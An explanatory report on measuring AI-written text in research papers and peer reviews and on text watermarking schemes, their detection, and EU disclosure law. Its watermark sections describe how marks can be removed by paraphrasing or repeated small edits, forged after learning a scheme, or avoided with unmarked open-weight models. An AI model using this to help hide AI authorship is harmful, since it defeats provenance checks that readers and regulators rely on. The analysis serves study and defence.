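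Holzwarth and colleagues expect changes in human writing habits to have a small, slow effect compared with direct AI editing, but high estimates are sensitive to these changes. To compare countries, they used a fixed set of marker words, and 95 percent of all full papers from 2025 contained at least one. Their estimate of 68 percent AI use implies that they expected about 84 percent of papers to contain one even without AI. If changing human habits had raised that expected share to 90 percent, the same formula would put AI use at only 50 percent. The uncertainty around the 89 percent figure is therefore larger than its standard error of three percentage points.

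The timing of the change suggests that borrowing is not the main cause. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) tracked features such as sentence structure and em dashes, and tested whether their trends changed in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The researchers repeated the analysis with false dates in January of each year from 2018 to 2021. The trends often changed in the same direction at the false dates too, so scientific prose was probably already drifting. But the change was largest at the real date in 19 of 20 comparisons. Borrowing would probably have built up more gradually, as writers picked up habits from what they read.

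Surveys provide a check that does not depend on vocabulary. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70 percent of respondents said they used language models for writing assistance. That is close to their own estimate of 77 percent for the year, but the survey asked about people's general habits, whereas the estimate is a share of papers.

Newer models and more careful authors can lower the estimates. The excess vocabulary method relies on 379 marker words that stood out in abstracts from 2024. If later models use these words less, or authors delete them, the method will miss more AI-edited papers each year. The mixture method has the same problem when its AI samples come from an old model. Authors who pick up the marker words without using AI raise the estimates, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

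A third objection is that AI editing is not ghostwriting. If a scientist in Seoul has a model correct the English in their paper, the text may gain several marker words while every claim remains the scientist's own. In 2025, the estimated share of papers with AI involvement was 85 percent for South Korea and 28 percent for the United Kingdom. It was 37 percent across countries where most people speak English as a first language and 72 percent across the rest. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers, which Holzwarth and colleagues also list, 28 percent had used AI to edit a paper and 8 percent to write a first draft. Much of the AI use in biomedical papers is therefore probably help with language, though researchers may be more willing to admit to editing than to drafting.

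Heavier use is growing too, at least in AI research. NeurIPS ran the same version of Pangram on submissions from 2025 and 2026 and counted the papers with at least half of their text windows flagged. In the track for datasets and evaluations, the share rose from 5.6 to 43.7 percent. Among position papers, which argue for a view, it rose from 28.5 to 70.5 percent, even though the 2026 rules for that track required authors to do the writing themselves. None of 159 similar papers from 2022 reached that level of flagged text. The organisers also tested the detector on versions of ten human passages that a model had reworked. Pangram flagged none that the model had only proofread or lightly copyedited, but it flagged text that a model had written from a one-sentence plan. Ten passages are too few to rule out occasional mistakes, but light editing is unlikely to explain a rise of this size.

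### Peer reviews

A peer review is meant to give editors an expert's own judgement, so a fully generated review misrepresents the source of the judgement as well as the wording. Reviews are usually anonymous to the paper's authors, but the editors or conference organisers know whom they asked.

Liang and colleagues applied the mixture method to reviews for four AI conferences held soon after ChatGPT's release.

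| Conference | Estimated AI share of sentences | Estimate for reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2023 (language processing) | 16.9% | No data |
| ICLR 2024 (machine learning) | 10.6% | 1.6% |
| NeurIPS 2023 (machine learning) | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| CoRL 2023 (robotics) | 6.5% | 2.4% |

The last column shows how much AI text the method finds in text that should contain almost none. Reviews for 15 journals in the *Nature* family showed no significant rise in AI text. At the conferences, the estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews whose writers reported low confidence, and among reviewers who replied less to authors. These correlations are consistent with hurried reviewers using AI as a shortcut, but they don't establish that this is the cause.

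By late 2025 the share at ICLR was considerably higher. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that Pangram's detector had classified 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. On human reviews from 2022, the detector had mistaken about one in 1,000 for lightly AI-edited and none for fully AI-generated. Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), a summary of a *Nature* report, gives the total as 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers. Reviewers had an average of five papers to assess in two weeks.

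The 21 percent for 2026 is a share of reviews, while the 10.6 percent for 2024 is a share of sentences. But Emi found that AI reviews were longer than human ones, so the fully generated reviews alone should contain at least 21 percent of the sentences. If both estimates are roughly right, the AI share of ICLR's review text at least doubled in two years.

The papers at the same conference contained less AI text than the reviews. Pangram found that 9 percent of submissions were more than half AI-generated. Authors could draft with a model if they disclosed it, and ICLR (2025) confirmed that the disclosure rule also applied to reviewers. ICLR (2026) later reported that the organisers had run two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated.

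Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave papers higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were handing over their judgement as well as their writing. Lenient or hurried reviewers may also be more likely to use a model, which could explain the higher scores. A randomised experiment can better separate these explanations. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes one at ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, which randomly assigned some reviewers to either a complete ban on language models or a policy that allowed limited help. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 percent longer.

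However, the experiment compared two policies, and many reviewers did not follow theirs. In a later anonymous survey, 22.5 percent of those under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive policy reported at least one use that it prohibited. The survey received 1,486 responses, and the conference had more than 17,000 reviewers, so the rates among all reviewers could be quite different. Rule-breaking also reduced the contrast between the groups, so the experiment may have missed an effect of AI on scores.

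Some AI reviews are disclosed. King and Worthington (2026) note in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that the AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In their own experiments, they found that AI reviews scored higher than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they constructed. An AI review can therefore be useful and still mislead an editor who wanted a particular expert's opinion.

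### Do researchers who use AI publish more?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before formal publication) from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law), dating from January 2018 to June 2024. The study counted researchers as AI adopters from the first month in which one of their abstracts scored above a detection threshold, then compared their output with that of similar researchers who had not adopted AI. Adoption was associated with a rise in output of 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN.

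The study also found that complex writing had become a worse guide to quality. Among papers without signs of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, while among AI-assisted papers the more complex ones were less likely to have done so. Publication by a fixed date is a rough measure of quality, since good papers can take years to appear. But reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

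The result on output is more doubtful. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that the way the team dated adoption can create a rise where none exists. If every abstract had a 5 percent chance of being flagged, a researcher who posted one paper in a month would have a 5 percent chance of counting as a new adopter, while one who posted four would have a chance of about 19 percent. The "adoption" month therefore tends to be busy, and the months before it, which by definition contain no flags, tend to be quiet. Output then seems to rise after adoption even if the researcher's habits never changed. Renault and colleagues found similar rises when they flagged papers at random, when they used neutral keywords and when they looked only at years before ChatGPT.

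*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) replies that these tests exaggerate the problem. If AI increases output, random flags will tend to fall in the months after a real adopter's output has surged, so the tests pick up part of the real effect. The random flags selected true adopters 1.3 to 1.5 times as often as chance would predict. This is a good reason not to dismiss the whole rise as an artefact, but AI cannot explain a rise in data from before ChatGPT, so the figures of 36 to 60 percent are probably too high.

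### The jump in arXiv submissions

Counting papers requires neither AI detectors nor marker words. *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) fits a steady growth trend with seasonal variation to arXiv's monthly submissions and looks for dates when the growth rate changed. The paper discloses that an AI agent carried out the analysis and wrote the first draft under Contaldi's direction.

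arXiv submissions outside computer science grew by about 8 percent a year from 2022 to late 2025, in line with the site's long-term rate, with no visible effect from ChatGPT's release. Total submissions then rose above trend between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released models that could carry out long tasks with little supervision. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17 percent above trend, or roughly one extra paper in every seven submitted.

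The finding that AI users became more productive is consistent with the lack of an earlier jump in the number of arXiv papers. If a tenth of researchers had adopted AI by mid-2024 and each produced 36 percent more papers, the total would have risen by only 3.6 percent. Growth on arXiv normally varies by more than that from year to year.

Mathematics changed most, with 3,945 papers posted in September 2025 and 8,203 a year later, not counting those also listed under computer science. About two-thirds of this growth came from an increase in the number of authors, so a few people submitting in bulk cannot explain it. From January to September 2026, the number of single-author papers was 70 percent higher than a year earlier in mathematics and 71 percent higher in condensed matter physics. In quantitative biology it rose 44 percent, even though the field's total output fell.

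The increase was generally larger in theoretical fields than in experimental ones, as one would expect if models can do much of the work that doesn't require experiments. For example, growth sped up in theoretical particle physics but slowed in experimental particle physics. The evidence that AI caused this pattern is still indirect, because another change that affected theoretical fields in early 2026 could also produce it, although Contaldi knows of no such change.

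Submission counts also don't directly measure AI writing. A mathematician might have a model find a proof and then write the paper alone, which could raise the count without adding any AI text. If the mathematician instead found the proof alone and had a model write it up, that would add AI text but might not change the count.

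## Can a watermark show that a model wrote a text?

Detectors and word counts infer AI writing from its style. A watermark is a pattern that a developer builds into a model's word choices. The text reads like ordinary prose, but someone with a secret key can check for the pattern. The pattern remains when a user copies the text into an email or a publisher's form, because it is in the words.

A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, which leaves room for a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "grey" or "overcast" without changing much. A watermarking scheme uses a key to influence or determine hundreds of these small choices. No single word proves anything, but the key's owner can test whether the choices as a whole agree with the key more often than expected by chance.

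### Favouring a secret list of words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced the green-list method, which uses the key to make some words more likely than others. Before the model writes each token, a program combines the key with the previous token to produce a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs. The program uses this number to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list, containing a fixed fraction g of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest. It then adds a bonus to every green token's score, and the model picks a token as usual.

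Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 60 percent and "overcast" 40 percent, and only "overcast" is green. A typical bonus multiplies the odds of a green word by about 7.4, which raises the probability of "overcast" to 83 percent. If the previous word had been different, "grey" might have been green.

The detector doesn't need the language model. It uses the key to rebuild the lists, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would produce:

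```
z = (count - g × T) / sqrt(T × g × (1 - g))
```

T is the number of tokens in the text. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A text with 80 has a surplus of 30, so z is about 4.9. If each token is an independent trial, an unmarked text would contain 80 or more about twice in a million tries. Repeated phrases break this independence, so a well-designed detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

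With the same 40 percent of green tokens, a 100-token text would have a z of only 3.5, and a 50-token text a z of 2.4. About one unmarked text in 100 scores above 2.3, so the 50-token text would be weak evidence of a watermark at best.

The method's main drawback is that the bonus makes the model use some words more often than it otherwise would. A small bonus does little harm to the prose but makes the mark harder to detect.

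### Putting the key in the randomness

In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed replacing the random numbers that a model uses to choose between words with numbers calculated from the key and the preceding words. This leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026), from the French AI company Mistral, compares the scheme to simulating coin tosses from a secret starting number. The tosses look fair, but anyone with the starting number can replay them. An ordinary coin would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching 12 of them in a row.

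In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding words give every candidate token a number r between 0 and 1. The program then writes the token with the largest value of:

```
r^(1/p)
```

Here p is the probability that the model gave the token. Suppose that "grey" (p = 0.6) gets r = 0.5 and "overcast" (p = 0.4) gets r = 0.7. Their values are 0.32 and 0.41, so the program writes "overcast". Over many different contexts, the program still picks "overcast" 40 percent of the time. Researchers call such a scheme distortion-free. *TTMark* (2026) defines this to mean that the probabilities, averaged over all possible keys, are identical to the model's own.

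The chosen tokens tend to have high values of r, so the detector adds up -ln(1 - r) for every token in the text. In unmarked text, each token contributes 1 on average. In marked text, a choice between two equally likely words contributes 1.5 on average. After 100 such choices, the total should be about 150 instead of 100, a gap of five standard deviations. When the model gives one word all the probability, that word is chosen whatever its r, and it contributes 1 on average, as in unmarked text. A 100-token passage with only 20 such two-way choices would score about 110, which could easily be chance.

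A distortion-free scheme can still make a model repetitive. The same key and preceding words always lead to the same choice, so two people who enter the same prompt may get the same answer. Mistral's scheme keeps several secret sets of keys and picks one at random for each request, which restores variety but makes the watermark slightly harder to detect.

### Choosing words by tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses words through a keyed tournament. In its simplest form, the program draws two candidates using the model's probabilities, and it may draw the same word twice. The key and the preceding words determine a score of 0 or 1 for every word in the vocabulary. The program picks the candidate with the higher score, or chooses at random if they tie. The full method runs many knockout rounds, with new scores in each.

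With the same two words as before, one round gives these results:

| Score of "grey" | Score of "overcast" | Chance that the program writes "overcast" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 0 | 1 | 64% |
| 1 | 0 | 16% |

Suppose a model is choosing between two words, with a 40 percent chance of picking the first and a 60 percent chance of picking the second. The watermark uses a secret key to give each word a score of 0 or 1, draws two candidates from the model, and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. The first word's chance rises to 64 percent if only it scores 1, falls to 16 percent if only the second word does, and stays at 40 percent if the scores are equal. All four combinations of scores are equally likely, so the first word's average chance is 40 percent, the same as without a watermark. The detector uses the key to look up the score of each word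 in the text and takes the average. Unmarked text averages 0.5, while choices like this one average 0.62.

Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* points out that a word with a probability of 94 percent fills nearly every place in the tournament and wins regardless of its score. In the one-round version, the average score for such a choice is only 0.53. The watermark is therefore strong only where the model has real alternatives.

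Google DeepMind tested whether watermarking affects text quality by giving some Gemini users a watermarked model. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference from those of other users. A controlled comparison by human raters also found no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text.

### From OpenAI's unreleased tool to general use

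The *Wall Street Journal* revealed in August 2024 that OpenAI had developed working prototypes of a text watermark about two years earlier but had not released them, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2024). Internal documents described the watermark as "99.9% effective". A survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. But almost 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it had a watermark, Search Engine Journal reported.

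Publicly, OpenAI focused on other problems with its watermark. The mark survived local changes such as paraphrasing but was weaker after translation or rewording by another model. The company also feared the mark would disproportionately affect some groups, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*.

Companies began to watermark text widely in 2026 because a new European Union rule requires them to make AI output machine-detectable. Anthropic announced in August that new Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text. The company applies the mark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit marking to one region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark covers the company's apps, its programming interface (API) and the Claude models that Amazon, Google and Microsoft host. Anthropic has since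 added the mark to older models such as Claude Opus 4.5, though the mark may be unreliable in those models if a developer changes the random sampling settings.

OpenAI followed on 5 October with a scheme called textGrain. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which introduced the plan, describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company said it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, its programming agent, in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere can turn on the watermark for selected models, but it is off by default. So a columnist in New York gets marked text from a current Claude model but normally not from ChatGPT.

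InfoQ (2026) reports that Google uses the SynthID watermark in Gemini and has released a text version as open-source software. Anyone can run that software with their own key, but it can't detect Gemini's watermark without Google's key.

Few people can check for any of these marks. Anthropic offers its detector privately to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to businesses that have to verify their own output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. According to the newsletter writer mvidmar, Google's detector still had a waiting list for journalists and researchers in May 2026. Most readers who suspect that a model wrote a newspaper column therefore cannot test it, as Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

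### How often the mark is found

Rijo reports some detection rates that OpenAI has published for textGrain. Set for a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). OpenAI described the rates as "substantially lower" for mathematics, where a writer has less freedom in choosing words. When 25 percent of the words had changed, detection fell to 17 percent.

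Mistral reports better results for its own scheme, which detected 91 to 95 percent of marked 256-token outputs with a target false positive rate of 0.1 percent. In Mistral's tests, it outperformed SynthID-Text, textGrain and the scheme in *TextSeal2* (2026) when the schemes were adjusted to have a similar effect on variety. OpenAI found that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tested, which included SynthID-Text. Each company has ranked its own scheme first or joint first, so a comparison by outsiders would be more convincing. Qin, Tu and colleagues made such a comparison of eight earlier methods on seven tasks in *EntroBench*, and found that none performed consistently across predictable and open-ended text.

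The odds formula used for detectors also works for watermarks. At 80 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false positive rate, detecting a mark multiplies the odds that a marked model wrote the text by 80. If 3 percent of the op-eds tested came from OpenAI's marked models, about 71 percent of the positive results would be correct. With Mistral's figures, about 97 percent would be. The 3 percent must be the share written with one provider's marked models, which is smaller than the share written with any AI.

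A missing watermark is weaker evidence than a detected one. For an unedited 200-token passage, it divides the odds that the text came from the marked model by about five. If someone has changed a quarter of the words, the odds fall by only about 16 percent.

### Proofreading, translation and rewriting

A model asked to correct a draft usually returns the whole text, but the watermark hardly appears in it. The model assigns nearly all the probability to each word it copies, so the key can influence only the corrections. Anthropic says there may be too few of these for the mark to be detected. A translation carries the mark throughout, because the model chooses every word. If a novelist wrote an essay in Korean and translated it with Claude, the translation would be marked even though every idea and image was the novelist's own.

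Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that companies that draft press releases by hand and have Claude clean them up could also end up with marked documents. EU law exempts standard editing such as grammar correction from the duty to mark, but Anthropic marks everything its models write, according to The Next Web (2026). A grammar check should still rarely produce a detectable mark, but a clean-up that rewrites most sentences probably will.

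Anthropic acknowledges that its test cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), OpenAI likewise warns that a watermark doesn't measure how much a person contributed or determine who owns the text. A detected mark would be strong evidence that the text passed through a model at some stage, though perhaps in an editor's hands. That would matter if the writer denied using AI at all, but it would add nothing if the writer had already admitted to having a model polish the draft.

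Editing a model's output weakens the watermark disproportionately, because each check depends on several adjacent tokens. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random in the 200-token text with 80 green tokens, 56 percent of the green-list method's checks survive, because each requires a token and the one before it to be unchanged. The expected surplus of green tokens falls from 30 to 17, and z from 4.9 to 2.8. If the key were combined with the previous four tokens instead of one, each check would require five unchanged tokens in a row. Only 24 percent would survive, and z would fall to about 1.2, well within the range of chance. OpenAI's scheme may work differently, so these figures may not apply to it.

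A watermark can survive paraphrasing if the text is long enough. After people had thoroughly paraphrased text with a green-list watermark, a detector could still find the mark with about 800 tokens on average, even at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Paraphrasers often leave short runs of words intact, and these add up over several pages. The researcher Sebastian Raschka adds that a person without the key doesn't know which words carry the mark, so removing it takes many changes, which may make the text worse.

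Anthropic expects its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and suggests that a text with every word replaced is arguably no longer AI-generated. That is true of the wording unless another model did the rewriting, in which case the text is still entirely AI-written and the test would find nothing.

### Is a permanent mark possible?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that any watermark can be removed without ruining the text. Their proof assumes that the person removing the watermark can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the original request. It also assumes that this person can make small random changes that often preserve the text's quality, and that enough of these changes can turn any good answer into almost any other.

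In the proof, someone makes such changes over and over, keeping only those that leave the answer as good as before. After enough steps, the result is close to a random choice from all good answers, with almost no trace of the model's first answer and no relation to the key. A detector that rarely flags unmarked text must therefore rarely flag this result. The argument does not depend on how the mark works, and the person needs neither the key nor a model as capable as the one that wrote the text. In experiments, the researchers removed the marks of three schemes, including Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green lists, with only a minor loss of quality.

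The assumption about judging quality is plausible for an ordinary essay, since most people can recognise a decent paragraph more easily than they can write one. It is less plausible for a long technical argument, where a small change can introduce an error that only an expert would notice. The assumption about small changes is doubtful for some kinds of text. Turning one good detective story into another with a different murderer would mean changing dozens of clues together, and most of the versions in between would make no sense. But removing a watermark may not require a different story, since rewording the same one could be enough.

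The theorem also doesn't show that removal is quick or easy. Most people who publish AI text under their own names are unlikely to run thousands of rounds of small changes, and many will paste the model's answer as it is. Brookings, a US research institute, concluded that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that watermarks identify most text from popular models. It expected watermarks to be of limited use in high-stakes settings, where someone has a strong reason to remove them.

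### Forged marks and separate keys

A watermark can also appear on text that the provider's model never wrote. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) found that an outsider could learn a scheme's pattern from a large sample of marked text and, for less than $50, forge or remove marks with an average success rate above 80 percent. They tested green-list schemes, which use a bonus to make some word combinations unusually common. The result may not carry over to Claude's or ChatGPT's marks, but it is a reason not to treat a watermark as proof that a provider's model wrote the text.

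Combining the key with more of the preceding words makes the pattern harder for a forger to learn, because each combination of words occurs less often. But it also makes the watermark easier to break by editing, as the calculation above shows.

The risk of forgery helps explain why companies restrict access to their detectors. Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out that a developer could publish the detection program, so that a social media platform could run it, or keep it private behind an API. Publishing the key would let anyone check a text, but also produce text with a valid mark. Even a public detector that hid the key would let people test altered versions of a text until the mark disappeared. OpenAI gave a different reason for keeping its detector off the public web, saying that it could miss marks and give false positives.

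Each provider has its own key and may use its own scheme, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT or Gemini. An editor who wanted to check an op-ed against all three would need three approvals and three tests, and each test would add to the chance of a false positive. Three independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 1 percent, would together flag about 3 percent of unmarked articles.

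### Models that run without a mark

All the schemes described so far add the watermark while the provider's computers choose words. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose numerical settings (weights) are public, controls that step and can use ordinary random numbers, which leave no watermark. The company that published the model can watermark text from the version it hosts, but it can't force other people to watermark text from their own copies.

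Christ, Gunn and colleagues designed a watermark for open models that changes the weights themselves, so the text contains a detectable pattern whatever program runs the model. They prove that nobody can remove the mark, under certain assumptions about what an attacker knows. This is compatible with *Watermarks in the Sand*, because the two proofs rest on different assumptions about the attacker's abilities. Developers of open models would also have to choose to include the mark, and the models already in circulation don't have it.

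Some providers will probably never watermark their output, as Axios observed in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). People who want to hide their use of AI have the strongest reason to choose those providers. Watermark tests could then mostly catch people who weren't trying to deceive anyone, such as those who used a chatbot to translate their own work.

### Signed files and stored outputs

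The EU law doesn't prescribe a technique, and Adobe Experience League lists metadata and logging among the alternatives to watermarks. Signed metadata is a note attached to a file that records where the file came from. The provider calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key and detect later changes, because they produce a different code. The main standard is C2PA, which camera manufacturers also use. A valid signature is far stronger evidence than a statistical score because it can't occur by chance.

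The note can also disappear when someone uploads a file, changes its format or takes a screenshot, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains. Prose loses it even more easily, because copying a paragraph out of a document leaves the metadata behind. Anthropic attaches signed notes to supported files, such as images, and provides a free public checker for them. OpenAI's public checker covers images and audio. Neither checker can help with a column pasted into an email.

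A provider can also keep a copy of everything its models write and search the copies for a match. In *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this with a database of 15 million outputs. They searched for passages with a similar meaning rather than identical wording. The method found 80 to 97 percent of paraphrased AI passages, with a false positive rate of 1 percent.

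Stored conversations could show an investigator whether a user submitted a finished draft for polishing or asked for an article in one line, because they contain the user's request as well as the model's reply. Watermarks and metadata cannot show this. (The draft might still have come from a different model.) But providers delete many of these records. OpenAI keeps API requests and replies for about 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none, according to andreisavine in *AI watermarking is not the real trap*. Suspicions about a published text often arise months after its author wrote it. Keeping every conversation for years would make such checks possible, but it would seriously invade the privacy of people who have deceived nobody.

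| Record | What it can show | Who can check it | How it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The text probably passed through one provider's model | The provider and approved users | Rewriting, translation, short excerpts |
| Signed metadata | A named provider's system made or processed the file | Anyone | Copying out the text, format changes, screenshots |
| Stored conversation | What the user submitted and what the model returned | The provider | Deletion |

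A watermark need not identify the user, and Anthropic says that its mark contains nothing about the person, organisation or conversation. Researchers have designed "multi-bit" marks that can carry a message, as in *CertMark* (2026). A provider could in principle use one to store an account number, which would link a text to a customer and reduce privacy more than a mark that shows only that a model wrote the text.

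### What a corpus builder can do without the keys

Someone collecting web pages can't see these marks. In a distortion-free scheme, the word choices look like ordinary random ones to anyone without the key, so analyzing a single page can't show them whether it is marked.

The age of a text can limit watermark detection as seriously as lack of access does. Claude's and ChatGPT's watermarks date from the second half of 2026, when AI writing was already common on the web. Nearly all of their text in existing collections is unmarked, and providers can't add a mark to it now.

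For newer pages, a builder who qualifies as an independent researcher could apply for access to the detectors, but a commercial company that collects training data might not qualify. Even if the builder had access, deleting every flagged page would remove many human-written ones. Among a million human-written pages, three tests with a false positive rate of 1 percent each would wrongly flag about 30,000. Lowering each test's rate to 0.1 percent would reduce that to about 3,000, but the tests would miss more of the marked pages. Text from unmarked models would also remain in the collection, so the builder could not claim that the remaining pages were all human-written.

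Estimating the share of marked text is more practical. The builder could send a random sample to a provider, which would need to return only the number of positive results, and then apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. Suppose 5 percent of the sample tests positive and the false positive rate is 1 percent. If the test catches 80 percent of marked pages, the true share is about 5 percent. If editing has reduced that rate to 40 percent, the true share is about 10 percent. The estimate depends on how much people edit AI text before publishing it, which nobody has measured for the web as a whole.

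A builder can also create their own key. Meta's *Post-hoc LLM watermarking toolkit* has a language model rephrase existing documents while adding a mark. If another developer later trains a model on those documents, the new model may pick up a faint version of the mark, which the key's owner can test for. The owner of a set of test questions can use this to check whether a model has trained on them. The method is unsuitable for an archive of human prose because the rephrasing would turn every document into AI-edited text.

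Watermark keys could be most useful for checking ordinary detectors. Nobody has been able to measure directly how much published AI text these detectors catch. A provider could search recent web pages for its own watermark, using a very strict cut-off, and share the addresses of the matches. Researchers could then count how many of those pages Pangram or Binoculars also flags. This figure would overstate how well the detectors do on the rest of the web, because the matches would mostly be long, lightly edited passages, which are also the easiest for detectors to catch.

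## Who has to disclose AI writing, and who does?

Several companies started watermarking text in 2026 because of the European Union's AI Act. Article 50 of the Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it. It also requires some of those who publish the output to tell readers that AI produced it, but this second duty covers far less text.

### What the EU requires

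The marking duty has applied to new AI systems since 2 August 2026 and, since 2 December, to those already on the market. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) exempts translations, spelling and grammar corrections, and minor stylistic polishing, but not summaries or rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning.

The Commission also expects providers to give the people likely to see the text a way to detect that it is AI-generated. It is unclear whether the restricted access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's text detectors satisfies this. According to *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will use them as their main aid to interpretation.

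The duty to tell readers falls on "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. They must label AI-generated or AI-altered text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. In the Commission's broad reading, informing the public includes expressing opinions, and public interest extends from politics and health to any financial, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. AI-written fantasy novels and ordinary product descriptions need no label. Students who have a model write their homework are also exempt, because the duty does not cover purely personal use.

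A large exemption removes the duty to disclose if someone has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer has to examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spell-check is not enough, nor is quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the content. The exemption lapses if a model substantively changes the text after the editor signs off.

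A website that posts AI-generated articles on EU policy without review has to label them. So does someone who self-publishes an AI-written book on climate change that no competent person has checked. Violators can be fined up to €15 million or, for companies, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### A signed op-ed that a model drafted

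Suppose an economist asks a model for 800 words on interest rates, signs the result and sends it to a newspaper in Paris. An editor checks the figures, questions the argument and approves the piece, and the newspaper takes legal responsibility for it. The exemption applies even if the model wrote every word, so nobody has to tell readers that a model was used.

The exemption depends on whether someone competent checked the text and whether someone will answer for it, not on who wrote it. This is close to the traditional understanding of a ghostwritten column. Article 50 therefore does little about false names. If the newspaper published the same piece under an invented economist's byline, a proper review would still remove the duty to label it, though other laws against misleading consumers might apply.

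If no editor had checked the piece, the economist, rather than the newspaper, would probably have to label it for readers. The Commission treats a media outlet as the deployer when its own editors use AI, but not an organisation that only passes on other people's content and has no authority over how they used AI. The newspaper might not know that a model was involved.

A missing label in a European newspaper is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the article. The article could still contain a watermark, because the AI provider's duty to mark its output has no exemption for text an editor has reviewed.

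### The Code of Practice, and laws elsewhere

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June 2026. It has separate sections for providers and deployers. Providers that sign generally agree to combine signed metadata with a hidden watermark, because no single technique meets all of the Act's requirements. Simpler rules apply to plain text, which can't carry metadata. Providers also agree to offer detection tools, usually for free, and, by 2 February 2027, to have a way to make watermark detection work across companies. If that succeeds, editors may no longer need a separate test for each company's models.

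Deployers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to put a clear label where readers first encounter the text. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) adds that the Code encourages them to train staff and set up a way to handle missing or incorrect labels. Signing does not prove compliance, and authorities can still investigate. Companies that don't sign have to justify their own methods and can expect more questions.

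About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission. The providers' section has 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers' section has 219, including Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. The *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* are not on the list. A newspaper whose editors review everything probably has little to gain from signing, because the exemption already means it doesn't have to use the label.

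California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, but it does not cover plain text. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, also cover text. AI services must in many cases add a visible notice to the text they generate and a hidden label to the file's metadata, and people who post AI-generated content online have to declare it.

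### What newspapers ask of their writers

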